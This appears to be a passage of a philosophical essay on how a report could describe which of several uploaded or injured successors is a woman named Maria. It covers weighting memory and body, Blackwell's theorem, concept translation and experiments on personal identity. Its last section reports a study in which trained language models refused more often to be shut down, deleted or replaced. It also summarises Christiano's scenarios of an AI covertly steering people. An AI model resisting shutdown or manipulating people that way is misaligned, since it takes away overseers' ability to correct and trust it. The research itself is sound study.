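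The columns may also need different kinds of scale. Memories might be countable, but examiners may be able to say only that one person is more stubborn than another, not how much more, and having Maria's brain may be a yes-or-no matter. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses this problem for concepts such as welfare, democracy and biodiversity. It argues that combining such scales only seems impossible because of an overly restrictive view of measurement, but suggests that probably no single method will suit every case.

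Another way to avoid the problem doesn't involve measurement. In ordinary life, memory, character, brain and body nearly always stay together, so people seldom meet the patterns of facts that the proof relies on. This may explain how we can tell who is who without a theory of weights. It doesn't help with Maria, because her scans and injury have separated these relations.

The remaining option is to accept the dictator and let one relation decide. Morreau thinks this is contrary to the idea of overall similarity, which should balance one respect against another. An animalist such as Olson rejects that balancing. On his view, B is Maria because it is the same organism, and A is not, however many of her memories it has. His reason comes from a theory of what persons are, not from a ranking of what is valuable. A reporter that followed him would need no exchange rates between relations, but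 it would be siding with him against Parfit and Swinburne.

Most people who compare A with B do seem to want a balance, and for them, escaping the theorem shows that a consistent rule is possible but not which rule is right. The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden observe that the application of many words, including "similar", "healthy" and "democratic", depends on several underlying dimensions. Several ways of combining the dimensions may be acceptable, in which case there may be no definite answer to which of two things is more similar to a third.

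Morreau doubts that there are even rough rates of exchange. He borrows John Maynard Keynes's example of bookbindings. A book in blue morocco leather becomes less like a book in red morocco if a binder changes the leather to calf. If the binder then dyes the calf red, Morreau says, the closer match in colour doesn't make up for the poorer match in leather. Similarly, if someone who resembles you puts on a little weight, it is hard to believe there is a fact about how much warmer they must become to resemble you as closely as before. He concedes that this is an empirical matter and that some exchange rates may yet be found, as physicists unexpectedly found one between space and time.

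Sometimes people can make up a rate. Morreau imagines a sports car built partly from pieces salvaged from the one James Dean crashed in. Car enthusiasts and their lawyers might agree on how many original parts it needs to count as the same car. Morreau assumes his readers won't accept such a ruling about themselves.

### Weights that belong to Maria

Morreau takes that point from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose theory of identity uses weights. In *Personal Identity through Time*, Nozick (1981) argues that a later being is Maria only if it is her closest continuer. A continuer is something whose properties grow out of hers, so a stranger who resembled her by chance wouldn't qualify. To be Maria, a continuer must also be close enough to her and closer than anything else. The theory is a schema, and Nozick says it doesn't determine which dimension, or which weighted sum of dimensions, fixes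 closeness, so somebody has to fill in those details.

On the scores above, and assuming the winner is close enough to Maria, A is Maria if p is below about 0.30 and B is Maria if p is above it. If they tie, neither is. Nozick treats the ship of Theseus the same way. If continuity through gradual repair and having the original planks carry equal weight, the repaired ship and the ship rebuilt from the old planks tie, and neither is the original, though either would have been if it had existed alone. He also considers requiring the closest continuer to win by a clear margin. Under that rule, neither A nor B would be Maria for a range of weights around 0.30.

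Nozick thinks we may feel free to sharpen the concept of the same ship and decide which ship qualifies. But we aren't willing to think that whether some future being is us could be settled by stipulation. This leaves open where the weights for persons come from.

For Nozick, the weights come partly from the person. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) explains that his dimensions of closeness are the aspects of the world that the person cares about. People assign the weights rather than discover them, and can reassign them later. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) adds that the weights may differ between any two lives. The ordinary concept of a person sets some limits, since nobody can define himself as a number, but it leaves a good deal of freedom.

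If Maria cared little about her body, so that p was 0.1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.42. If p was 0.5, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.68. Two women with the same rows in their tables could therefore have different successors because they cared about different things.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, defend a more recent view of this kind, in which people's desires help determine which relation makes a later being the same person. They imagine that Martha expects to survive teletransportation and Phyllida expects not to. The two women agree on what the machine does, that there are no souls, and what "survive" means in English. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think both women can be right, each about herself, because the women's basic desires differ.

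On such a view, a reporter could give a verdict without expressing any values of its own. It would report how Maria weighted the relations, as it might report her taste in music. The verdict would still be value-laden in Arbital's sense, because no system could work it out without complicated information about what Maria cared about. And Maria may never have had an attitude precise enough to determine whether p is above or below 0.30. She paid for a scan, which suggests she didn't think only her body mattered, but perhaps she just wanted to leave her family something to talk to.

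Weights can also change after the scan. A may come to care almost entirely about memories, while B, after months of rehabilitation, may care mostly about the body. Each would then be the closest continuer by its own weights. Coburn (1985), in *Personal Identity Revisited*, raises a case like this in a note and supposes that there would be no fact of the matter about who is who. Using Maria's weights from before the scan would avoid the conflict, but someone would need a reason to prefer them to the weights A and B have now. A reporter could let whoever asks set the weights, but then the sister would be applying her own to Maria's life.

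### Leaving the columns separate

In his reply to Nozick, Parfit advised describing how, and how far, the various relations hold in such cases, and then trying to decide how much each matters, rather than forcing a verdict. This is the continuity report in outline, with the relations measured first and weighed afterwards.

A table with separate columns avoids most of these problems. It doesn't require weighing memories against brains, and it can't produce a circular ranking or let one column override the rest, because it doesn't combine the columns into a ranking. Its developers give up a complete ranking and keep only the comparisons that dominance settles. The sister learns that A is ahead of C on memories and traits and level with it on brain and body, and that the other five comparisons depend on what matters more to her.

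Nozick had anticipated a reply like Parfit's, and argued that the lower level has the same problem. A body replaces most of its cells over the years, and even its neurons exchange their molecules, so calling it the same body requires a judgment about what continues what. If we need the closest continuer schema there, he asked, why not begin with it? Parfit answered that using judgments of identity in most cases doesn't oblige us to use them in all. That seems right, and nobody doubts that B's body is Maria's. But the reporter still needs some judgments of this kind to fill in the table. For example, a person's memory of a summer may change a little each time they recall it, and an examiner has to decide when an altered memory is still the same one.

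Counting traits requires a similar decision. Suppose examiners rate Maria's generosity at eight out of ten and A's at six. Whether A has kept the trait depends on how large a difference they allow. A's count of 12 kept traits might be 9 under a strict rule and 16 under a lenient one, and D's lead on character could shrink or grow. The developers could print the ratings instead, which would make the table much longer, but they would still have chosen the ten-point scale and the questions behind it.

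Even the same count can give different impressions. A has lost 50 of Maria's memories and 8 of her traits, so it has lost more memories than traits. But those losses are 5% of her memories and 40% of her traits, which suggests that the damage is mainly to her character. Both descriptions are accurate, and a careful reporter could give both.

A column total also hides differences within the column. Adding up memories treats each one as equally important, and adding up traits counts kindness the same as punctuality. Experiments would have to show whether people weigh traits that evenly. Even A's lead over C depends on this equal weighting. A lacks 50 of Maria's memories, and C, which came from an older scan, might have all 50. If one is the memory of her sister's wedding, weighting memories individually could put C above A without any negative weights. The sister might well prefer that weighting,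 but she couldn't tell from the table that there was a choice of weights to make.

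## Would a complete report avoid the choice?

The problems with the sister's table come from leaving things out and adding things together. An obvious reply is that the reporter should do neither and should hand over everything it knows about Maria and her four successors. The executor, the judge and the sister could then each take what they needed, and nobody would have to decide for them what was important. A theorem from statistics makes this reply precise and shows it is correct under certain assumptions.

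### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments. An experiment's outcome depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the state of the world, so a report counts as one. Under a definition he took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision, people who act on the first can achieve any result they could achieve by acting on the second.

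The theorem connects this idea to garbling. Garbling a report means merging, dropping or randomly altering its contents without looking at the world again. A clerk who receives the full table garbles it by copying out only the memory column, or by tossing a coin to decide whether to change a figure. According to the theorem, one report is at least as useful as another to everyone who maximises expected utility, whatever their values and prior beliefs, exactly when someone could produce the second by garbling the first.

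Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes a report as a matrix P, where P_ij is the probability of outcome j if the world is in state i. Let Q be the matrix for another report. Then P is at least as informative as Q exactly when there is a matrix M, with no negative entries and with rows that each add up to 1, such that

PM = Q, which means that Q_ik = Σ_j P_ij M_jk for every i and k.

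Here M_jk is the probability that the clerk turns outcome j into outcome k. It doesn't depend on the state i, because the clerk sees only the report.

The easy direction of the proof is that anyone who has P can apply the clerk's garbling and then act as they would on Q, so they can't do worse than someone who has only Q. For the other direction, Börgers imagines a game in which one player chooses how to act on Q and the other chooses how to garble P. If P is at least as good as Q in every decision, the second player has a single garbling that does at least as well as Q against everything the first player might choose. Suppose this garbling made some outcome more likely than Q does in some state. The first player could then choose a decision in which people lose something only when that outcome occurs in that state. Q would do better in that decision, which is impossible, so the garbled P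 must match Q exactly.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove this harder direction only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and gave a new proof without that restriction.

The theorem strongly supports the continuity report. A verdict reached by applying a rule to the table is a garbling of the table, and so is any weighted score. Under the theorem's assumptions, nobody could do better with either than with the table itself. The exception would be a verdict that drew on something outside the table, such as where Maria's soul is, if a reporter could find that out.

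### The executor and the heir

Suppose Maria's will requires her executor to sell her house if her body has died and to keep it if her body is alive. B has been ill, and the executor thinks B is equally likely to be alive or dead. Following the will is worth 1 to him, and violating it is worth 0. A short report includes each successor's memories and traits but not whether B is alive, so he has to guess, and his expected value is 0.5. A full report includes whether B is alive, which raises his expected value to 1.

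Maria's niece, an heir, cares only about memory. She will share her inheritance with A if A has more than half of Maria's memories. Both reports include that figure, so she expects 1 either way. Leaving out the body doesn't affect her, but the executor loses half of what he could have had. The omission favours the heir, even though every figure in the short report is accurate and the developers may never have thought about either person.

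In Blackwell's terms, the full report has a different outcome for each state of B's body, so its matrix P has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The short report has the same outcome in both states, so its matrix Q has the rows (1) and (1). Merging the two outcomes of P produces Q. No garbling can turn Q back into P, because Q's identical rows stay identical whatever matrix we multiply them by.

The developers could instead keep the body and drop memory and character. Suppose the niece also starts with even odds, and that neither fact is evidence about the other.

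| Report | Executor expects | Niece expects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and character only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Body only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Neither short report is a garbling of the other, so the theorem doesn't rank them. Developers with room for only one must choose whose decision it will help.

They could not avoid choosing by including whichever fact carries more information, because the number of bits depends on how uncertain people are about a fact, not on the harm of getting it wrong. At even odds, each fact carries exactly one bit, so the rule produces a tie. If the executor were already 90% sure that B had died, the fact about the body would carry only 0.47 bits, and the rule would drop it. He would then sell the house, with a 10% chance that its owner was still alive.

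### More than anyone can read

A full report avoids this problem, but for an upload it would be enormous. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Storing the wiring diagram would take between one petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of their work, estimates that running a simulation on the scale of a human brain would take another 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

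*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280 books. At one megabyte of text per book, reading one petabyte would take about 137,000 such lifetimes.

Even the 1,000 memories in Maria's case are a lot to describe. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. At that rate, if the reporter described all 1,000 memories in an hour, each would get 3.6 seconds, or about 140 bits.

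People may act on information even more slowly than they hear it. Zheng and Meister put the rate at about 10 bits per second for a wide range of tasks. This limit applies to deciding what to do about a house, since even critics who exempt the unconscious control of movement accept it for deliberate thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. So even the amount of information a reader gets from a report, measured this way, depends on what the reader is trying to do.

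Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision maker can work out the best action for every possible outcome without spending time or effort, so extra information does no harm. Suppose instead that the full report has 200 items in random order, and that the executor has time to read only 40 of them. He has a 20% chance of reaching the item about B's body, so his expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A single sentence saying whether B was alive would have given him 1. A longer report can therefore be worse than a shorter one for a reader with limited time.

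The theorem also assumes that payoffs depend only on what someone does and on the state of the world. This leaves out anyone who would rather not know something. Maria's sister might be hurt to learn that A has forgotten her wedding, even if it didn't change anything she did.

Even an unlimited reader would not get a complete account, because an emulation matches a brain only at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which details are needed. Besides neurons and their connections, these might include hormones, glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Electron microscopes record very little of a brain's chemistry. If Maria's scan captured only her wiring, the reporter could not determine from it whether A's chemistry matches hers.

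### What the figures mean to the reader

The decision maker in the theorem knows the matrix P, which gives the probability of each outcome in each state, but Maria's sister doesn't. If the reporter gave her the strength of every connection in A's simulated brain, she wouldn't know how probable those numbers were if A was kind, or if it wasn't. Even "12 of 20 traits" depends on a counting rule that she may not know.

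Misunderstanding a report can be worse than having none. Suppose the executor reads "yes" in a column headed "death confirmed" and thinks it means that B is alive. If he makes this mistake every time, he will always do the wrong thing and score 0, when guessing would have given him an expected score of 0.5. Readers also need to know why a report leaves something out. If there is no column for the body, the sister can't tell whether the developers thought it was unimportant, the reporter didn't know, or there was nothing unusual to mention.

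A report can be complete only relative to a list of states, which Börgers calls "payoff-relevant". The theorem takes this list as given, but in practice someone also has to choose it. If the list doesn't distinguish a conscious A from an unconscious one, a report that never mentions consciousness can still count as complete. A list that served everyone would have to distinguish every possibility that mattered to anyone, and the developers would have to find out what those possibilities were.

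### From the AI's concepts to the sister's

To give the sister figures that she can understand, the reporter has to be a direct translator. Before he and his colleagues published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano described the translation as a map

c: S′ → S,

where S′ is the set of possible histories in the AI's model of the world and S is the set of possible histories in the human's. The reporter should first work out what probably happened according to the AI's model, then use c to translate the result, and only then answer the question. The map might group small parts into objects, or sort plants into the categories people use.

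The translation c from the AI's model to the human's will usually lose information. If the AI tracks bacteria and the human has no concept of them, c discards where the bacteria are. The human can say that Alice is sick, but the course of her illness will look partly random. In Blackwell's terms, c is a garbling. If c maps two histories in the AI's model to the same history in the human's, a person who would have acted differently in each can no longer do so.

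*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already proposed a similar map for a different purpose. An agent that replaces its model of the world needs some way to carry over goals it defined in the old one. The paper's map, φ, takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model. Written as a matrix, φ has rows that add up to 1, like Blackwell's M. The paper proposed choosing φ by comparing the structure of the two models and trying to make their predictions about sensory data agree. This choice doesn't depend on anyone's values, which would be an advantage for a reporter. But the distinction that matters most to the family, such as whether A feels anything, might barely affect those predictions.

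*Natural Latents* (2025) gives some reason to expect that good translations exist. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are functions of another's, even if the two have learned different models of the same environment. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. If "memory" and "stubborn" met the conditions, the reporter could work out what the sister meant by them from the AI's own concepts. But a function can give the same value for many different inputs, so she might still not learn about differences she had no concept for.

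Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem, but came to think, without much confidence, that it was probably tolerable. He imagines an AI that builds tiny machines for which people have no concept. After translation, people seem to be in control, though the machines could easily overpower them. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand.

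For example, the machines might slightly bias events in people's brains that seem random, so that people eventually decide to make as many paperclips as possible. People could know that something was wrong without understanding the machines, if they learned that these events consistently favoured paperclips. An AI that caused this, or could prevent it, would have to reason about those long-term effects in some way, and a reporter could try to translate that reasoning. Christiano also expects people who stay safe to learn the missing concepts eventually.

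This argument works well for many hidden differences between A and Maria. If some feature of A's program will make it cruel in five years, the reporter can warn the family that A will probably become cruel, even if it can't explain the feature. But Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people have "no way to ask about". The executor can't wait to decide about the house until someone has learned the missing concepts.

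Christiano also noticed that translation can force a reporter to round off complications. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill, the map must still translate this as "sick" or "not sick". He thought it would be better for the AI to describe the complication, even if it couldn't explain its whole model, though he didn't think safety required this. "Is A Maria?" forces the same kind of rounding. A continuity report discards less because it can describe the complication.

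### Answering questions on demand

The reporter could give a short report and then answer questions for as long as anyone has them. The executor would ask whether B is alive, the niece would ask how much A remembers, and each would expect 1 without reading anything else. The sister could ask whether A remembers her wedding, which she couldn't have learned from a column total. This removes the limit on length, since anyone can ask for a fact that the opening report leaves out.

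But the executor benefits only if he thinks to ask about B. If he asks with probability r, his expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5r, so at 60% he expects 0.8. If the opening report had mentioned B's body, he would have expected 1. The developers have to choose what the opening report includes, and people who don't ask further will hear only that. Order matters for a similar reason, apart from any effect of wording. If the sister first hears that A has 950 of Maria's memories, she may be satisfied and stop before hearing that A has kept only 12 of 20 traits.

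People also need to know what to ask. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. An attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. Similarly, if a scan could go wrong in a hundred ways and had gone wrong in one, a sister who asked about three at random would have a 3% chance of finding the fault.

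She could do much better by asking the reporter to check for every known fault and report any it finds. This works because people largely agree on what counts as a fault in a scan. It works less well for changes that some relatives would mind and others wouldn't, such as a different sense of humour or a new indifference to religion. If she asks for every difference between A and Maria, she again gets a report that nobody could read. If she asks "Is there anything else I should know?", the reporter has to estimate what she cares about.

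A reporter could also steer her by the order of its answers without saying anything false. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related danger, in which a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Beforehand, the viewer would not have cared which of many advertisements they saw. If nearly all versions of the viewer who saw a different advertisement would think devoting their life to paperclips was a bad idea, that is a reason to distrust the conclusion, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

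A similar check might work for reports on demand. If the sister would accept A as Maria after hearing the answers in one order, but not after hearing them in almost any other, she should be suspicious of that order. To run this check, an AI would have to predict how she would respond to conversations that never took place, and Christiano and colleagues say that making their version precise raises many complications. Someone would also have to decide which orders to compare.

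## Do the same facts lead listeners to the same verdict?

If the order of a reporter's answers could win Maria's sister over, their wording might too, even if every word was accurate. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams described the same operation in two ways, one that made it look like a way to survive and one that made it look like something to dread.

### One operation, two descriptions

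In Williams's first version, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two men, whom we can call Alan and Bill. Afterwards, the person with Bill's body has Alan's character and seems to remember Alan's life, and the person with Alan's body seems to remember Bill's. Before the swap, an experimenter announces that one of these two resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Alan and Bill must each say beforehand, on purely selfish grounds, who should get what.

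Suppose Alan asks for the money to go to the person with Bill's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim will complain that this isn't what he chose, because he remembers making Alan's choice. If Alan had asked for that person to be tortured, the victim would have to admit that he had chosen badly. Williams tries several combinations of choices, and they all suggest that Alan and Bill have exchanged bodies. A sensible person would then care where his memories and character were going, and not about his body.

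In the second version, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this announcement and everything else about your life. You will instead have apparent memories that fit another man's life, because they will come from his brain. Williams thinks you should be afraid at every step, since going mad before being tortured only makes things worse. But the same thing happens to Alan's body in the first version.

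Williams notes that the man in charge keeps saying "you", and so is "not very neutral". He also leaves out that somebody else will end up with your memories and $100,000. To find out whether this omission matters, Williams imagines a series of operations on Alan, each followed by torture:

1. Alan loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He also gets invented memories.
4. His new character and memories match Bill's.
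5. They come from Bill's brain, which stays as it was.
6. Bill also gets Alan's character and memories.

Alan surely has reason to fear the pain in the first case. If he has no reason to fear it in the last, he must lose that reason at some case in between or at the last one, and it is hard to say which. The last two cases differ only in what happens to Bill.

Williams says that calling some of these cases borderline, with no answer to whether the victim is Alan, may satisfy observers but gives Alan nothing he can use. Alan can't imagine feeling the torture without assuming that he will be there, and he can't prepare for an ambivalent sort of pain. Maria's sister is an observer, so a continuity report may be enough for her. Maria might have found the same report useless if she had asked, before the scan, whether she would be the one waking up in the computer.

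In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit simplified the second version by leaving out the other man. A surgeon operates on a patient who is conscious and in pain throughout, flipping switches that remove the patient's memories, replace them with apparent memories of being Napoleon, and finally give the patient Napoleon's character. It is hard to believe that at one of these switches the patient's pain stops and somebody else's begins. Parfit didn't think this refuted the psychological view of identity, because his cases of cell replacement raise the same problem for the view that identity depends on the body.

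A reporter could describe B in either of Williams's ways. "Maria had a brain injury and lost 800 of her memories" gives the same figures as "B has Maria's injured brain and 200 of her memories", but it assumes that B is Maria. Such assumptions are easy to miss. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) point out in *One—but not the same* that anyone who tells Reid's story and calls the boy, the officer and the general "he" has already described them as one individual. The sister's table has the same flaw. Its last column describes B as having "survived a brain injury", which implies that B existed before the injury.

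### What people say about Williams's cases

Williams relied on his own reactions. Nichols and Bruno tested whether other people share them in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010). *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, summarises some of the results. When Nichols and Bruno asked what a future person would need in order to be you, over 70% of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80% disagreed that this person could be you without any of your memories.

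Other participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain". So people seem to believe both that they couldn't exist without their memories and that they could feel pain after losing them. Williams told his first version in the third person and his second in the first person, but Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern with either wording.

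Tierney and colleagues suggest that people represent themselves in two ways. One is through general knowledge about themselves, which includes a list of their traits. Patients with amnesia so severe that they can't recall a single event from their lives may still know what their personalities are like. The other is through memories of particular events. An adult who recalls a childhood birthday takes the child to be himself, however much his character has changed since. Imagining a future event probably uses some of the same mechanisms, so people can imagine feeling an injection without asking which of their traits will remain. If this is right, questions about traits and questions about pain draw on different ideas of the self, and a reporter could prompt either idea by what it chose to mention.

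In a larger study, *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,517 people online and kept the 733 who answered the questions and passed the comprehension checks. Each person read one of eight stories, which varied the type of operation, whether it succeeded, and whether painful injections followed. In all eight, a majority said that they would survive or would feel the pain, even when the operation failed and wiped out their psychology. Because the majority answer was the same for every version, the study gives reason for caution about claiming that different versions produce contradictory verdicts.

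In a second round, with 1,109 people after exclusions, most still said they would survive when the story added that no stream of consciousness would connect them to whoever woke up. Latham and colleagues suggest that people may have a very minimal idea of survival, perhaps involving a soul with no features of its own, alongside more demanding ideas that they use for responsibility and for keeping track of one another.

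The stories still affected how many people said yes. In the brain transplant story without injections, significantly more people said they would survive if their psychology was preserved than if it was lost. When an operation failed, more people gave the answer that implied survival if the story included injections. The question also changed from "Do you survive the procedure?" to whether "you" would feel the pain, which presupposes that you will be there whether or not you feel it.

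The studies may disagree partly because they recorded answers differently. In a transplant case, Nichols and Bruno's participants rated survival from 0 to 9, and the average was 5.95 if their psychology was preserved and 4.09 if it wasn't. The second figure is just below the midpoint of 4.5, so a yes-or-no question could have produced a majority for survival. The safest conclusion is that describing an operation differently changes how many people think they would survive it but doesn't reliably reverse the majority verdict.

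Philosophers, who know these cases well, don't agree either. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 44% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19% towards a biological view and 15% towards a further-fact view. On a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 40% said the traveller dies and 35% said the traveller survives. On uploading, which the survey described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% said the person dies and about 27% said the person survives.

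SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that philosophers who think people survive teletransportation also tend to think they survive uploading. But more philosophers favoured a psychological view than thought uploading was survival, so some evidently accept the general theory without accepting that people survive uploading. The survey asked about replacing a brain with an emulation, whereas Maria's brain is still in B's skull. Philosophers might have answered differently about a scan that left the original behind.

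### Moral character and memory

Experiments suggest that people don't weigh all memories and traits equally, as the totals in the sister's table do.

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

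| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience took the average past the midpoint of 4, to the side that denies he is still Jim.

In another experiment, 209 people rated how much someone would change, from 0% to 100%, after taking a pill that removed a single trait or memory. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perceptual abilities 38%. Ratings varied widely within these groups. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting to work. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter to people's judgments partly because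 they are connected with relationships and morality.

Strohminger and Nichols also asked 118 people which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. Participants chose honesty in 89% of the trials that included it, and messiness in 6%. They chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten others, including intelligence and creativity. Belief in reincarnation made no difference. For a more ordinary case, the researchers asked 79 people to imagine meeting an old friend after 40 years. Moral changes were again rated highest, averaging 62% for their effect on the friend's "true self".

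The sister would therefore need to know which 8 of Maria's 20 traits A has lost. She may hardly care about the loss of caution, messiness and a sense of humour, but she may doubt that A is Maria at all if honesty and compassion are gone. On the earlier weighted averages of memory and character, D scores higher than A when memory gets less than about 35% of the weight. A reader with priorities like those of Strohminger and Nichols's participants might well give memory less than that, particularly if most of the listed traits were moral ones.

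A report that opens with memory puts A's strongest figure first, and one that opens with character puts D's first. The earlier figures might affect how people interpret the later ones, even if they read to the end. The evidence for this is indirect, because Strohminger and Nichols changed what Jim had lost, not the order in which people learned about it. Their results show that memory and character aren't interchangeable to readers, so a change in emphasis could matter.

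### Better or worse

Whether a trait has improved may matter more than how much it has changed. In 1848, an iron rod went through the head of railway worker Phineas Gage, and people who knew him reportedly said he was "no longer Gage" because he had become so unpleasant. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) wondered whether they would have said this if the accident had made him nicer.

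In one experiment, 140 people each read one of two stories. In one, a kind Phineas becomes cruel, and in the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then rated their own view on a scale from 1 (agreeing with a character who thinks there is one person throughout) to 7 (agreeing with a character who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists). The average rating was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

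Tobia found a similar difference with Parfit's story of a young Russian who plans to give his land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan. Years later, he asks her to release him from it. Another 140 people read either this story or one in which the young man wants to keep the land and later becomes more generous. Their answers averaged 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version. All four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale, so the direction of the change affected how strongly people held this view without reversing it.

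Tobia also discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes Charlie, an intellectually disabled man, highly intelligent until the effect wears off. Readers tend to see the intelligent Charlie as the same man as before, and his decline as a kind of death. Yet Charlie at the end is much more like Charlie at the beginning than the intelligent Charlie was, so a continuity report that counted similarities would put the first and last versions of him closest together.

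Tobia argues that if direction is irrelevant to identity, these reactions are poor evidence about identity, and "no longer Gage" may be an exaggeration, like "I am not myself today". If direction is relevant, it belongs in a theory of identity, and measuring only the size of a change is incomplete. Either way, a reporter faces an awkward decision about whether to include direction. A reporter who says only that "A's generosity score is two points from Maria's" omits what the sister is likely to react to, whether A is more or less generous than Maria.

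Schwenkler and colleagues argue that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English. This is a serious objection to treating either set of experiments as evidence about numerical identity, because some participants may have been judging only likeness. Tobia tried to avoid this problem by having one character say that the original man had ceased to exist, but Strohminger and Nichols's 0% to 100% ratings are harder to defend. The ambiguity is also a problem for a reporter, because the sister could decide that A is "not Maria" in one sense and tell a court that A is "not Maria" in the other.

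Taylor, Kalbach and Rose dispute the emphasis on morality. In one of their stories, a hacker of bad moral character has an accident, and they varied separately whether he kept his purpose and whether he kept his moral character. Across three studies, they found that judgments about identity depended directly on purpose and not on morality. If they are right, the sister may care most about whether A still does what Maria lived for. The table doesn't include this, and opening with moral traits would then give her the wrong emphasis.

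### Reading about how much people change

Another set of experiments comes closer to testing continuity reports themselves. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had some people read that the characteristics that make you who you are change radically around the time you leave college, and others read that these characteristics are fixed by the end of adolescence. Neither passage said how anyone should treat their future self. Tierney and colleagues report that people who had read about radical change were less willing to wait for a larger reward, presumably because they cared less about the future self who would receive it.

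Tierney and colleagues used the same method to study punishment. They asked 182 people to imagine that they had cheated in an exam a week or a year ago, and to say how much punishment they would deserve if someone found out now. As the researchers predicted, reading about change made little difference for an offence committed last week, but made people more lenient about one committed a year ago. When they asked another 132 people how anxious they would be about a root canal, the passages made no significant difference. This fits Williams's view that fear of pain doesn't depend on keeping one's memories and character.

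So a description of psychological continuity can change what people think someone deserves, even if it doesn't mention deserving. But these readers received conflicting information, and it may be reasonable to react differently when told that people change than when told that they don't. The passages also used the term "core identity", which a careful continuity report would avoid.

### Telling a model what "I" means

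In October 2026, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho published a related experiment on language models in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They took five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained five versions of each, one for each of the paper's rival rules. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. Hao and Ho removed from the dialogues anything that stated or implied a preference, intention, action or value judgment, and any claim about consciousness.

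They then asked each version to approve or refuse plans that would each end one of the things "I" might refer to. One plan was to replace the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and delete every copy. They also described another deployment with the same weights, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the model itself or a different individual.

| What "I" refers to | Published rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself |
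|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 70% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% |
| Objective | 8 | 80% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% |

The untrained models said the copy was them in fewer than 1% of answers. The version that identified with a running process never said so, as its rule implies.

Hao and Ho describe the figures for refusals as increases over the untrained models, but the rates they list for each model don't support this. The untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced about 97% of the time, so that rate could not have risen by 24 points. Averaging the listed rates gives changes from the untrained models of about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points, in the order of the table. One of the untrained models also declined to answer most of these questions, so its rates are based on very few decisions.

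The published figures are much closer to the gaps between each trained version and the other four, which are about 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24 points. This comparison is also better for judging the effect of wording, because all five versions had the same kind of training and differed only in what they were taught about "I".

The definitions also affected whether the models accepted a copy as a replacement. Hao and Ho proposed shutting a model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to another deployment. The version that identified with its weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy, but only 18% when it was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time. Nobody had told the trained models that survival was good or that a copy was good enough.

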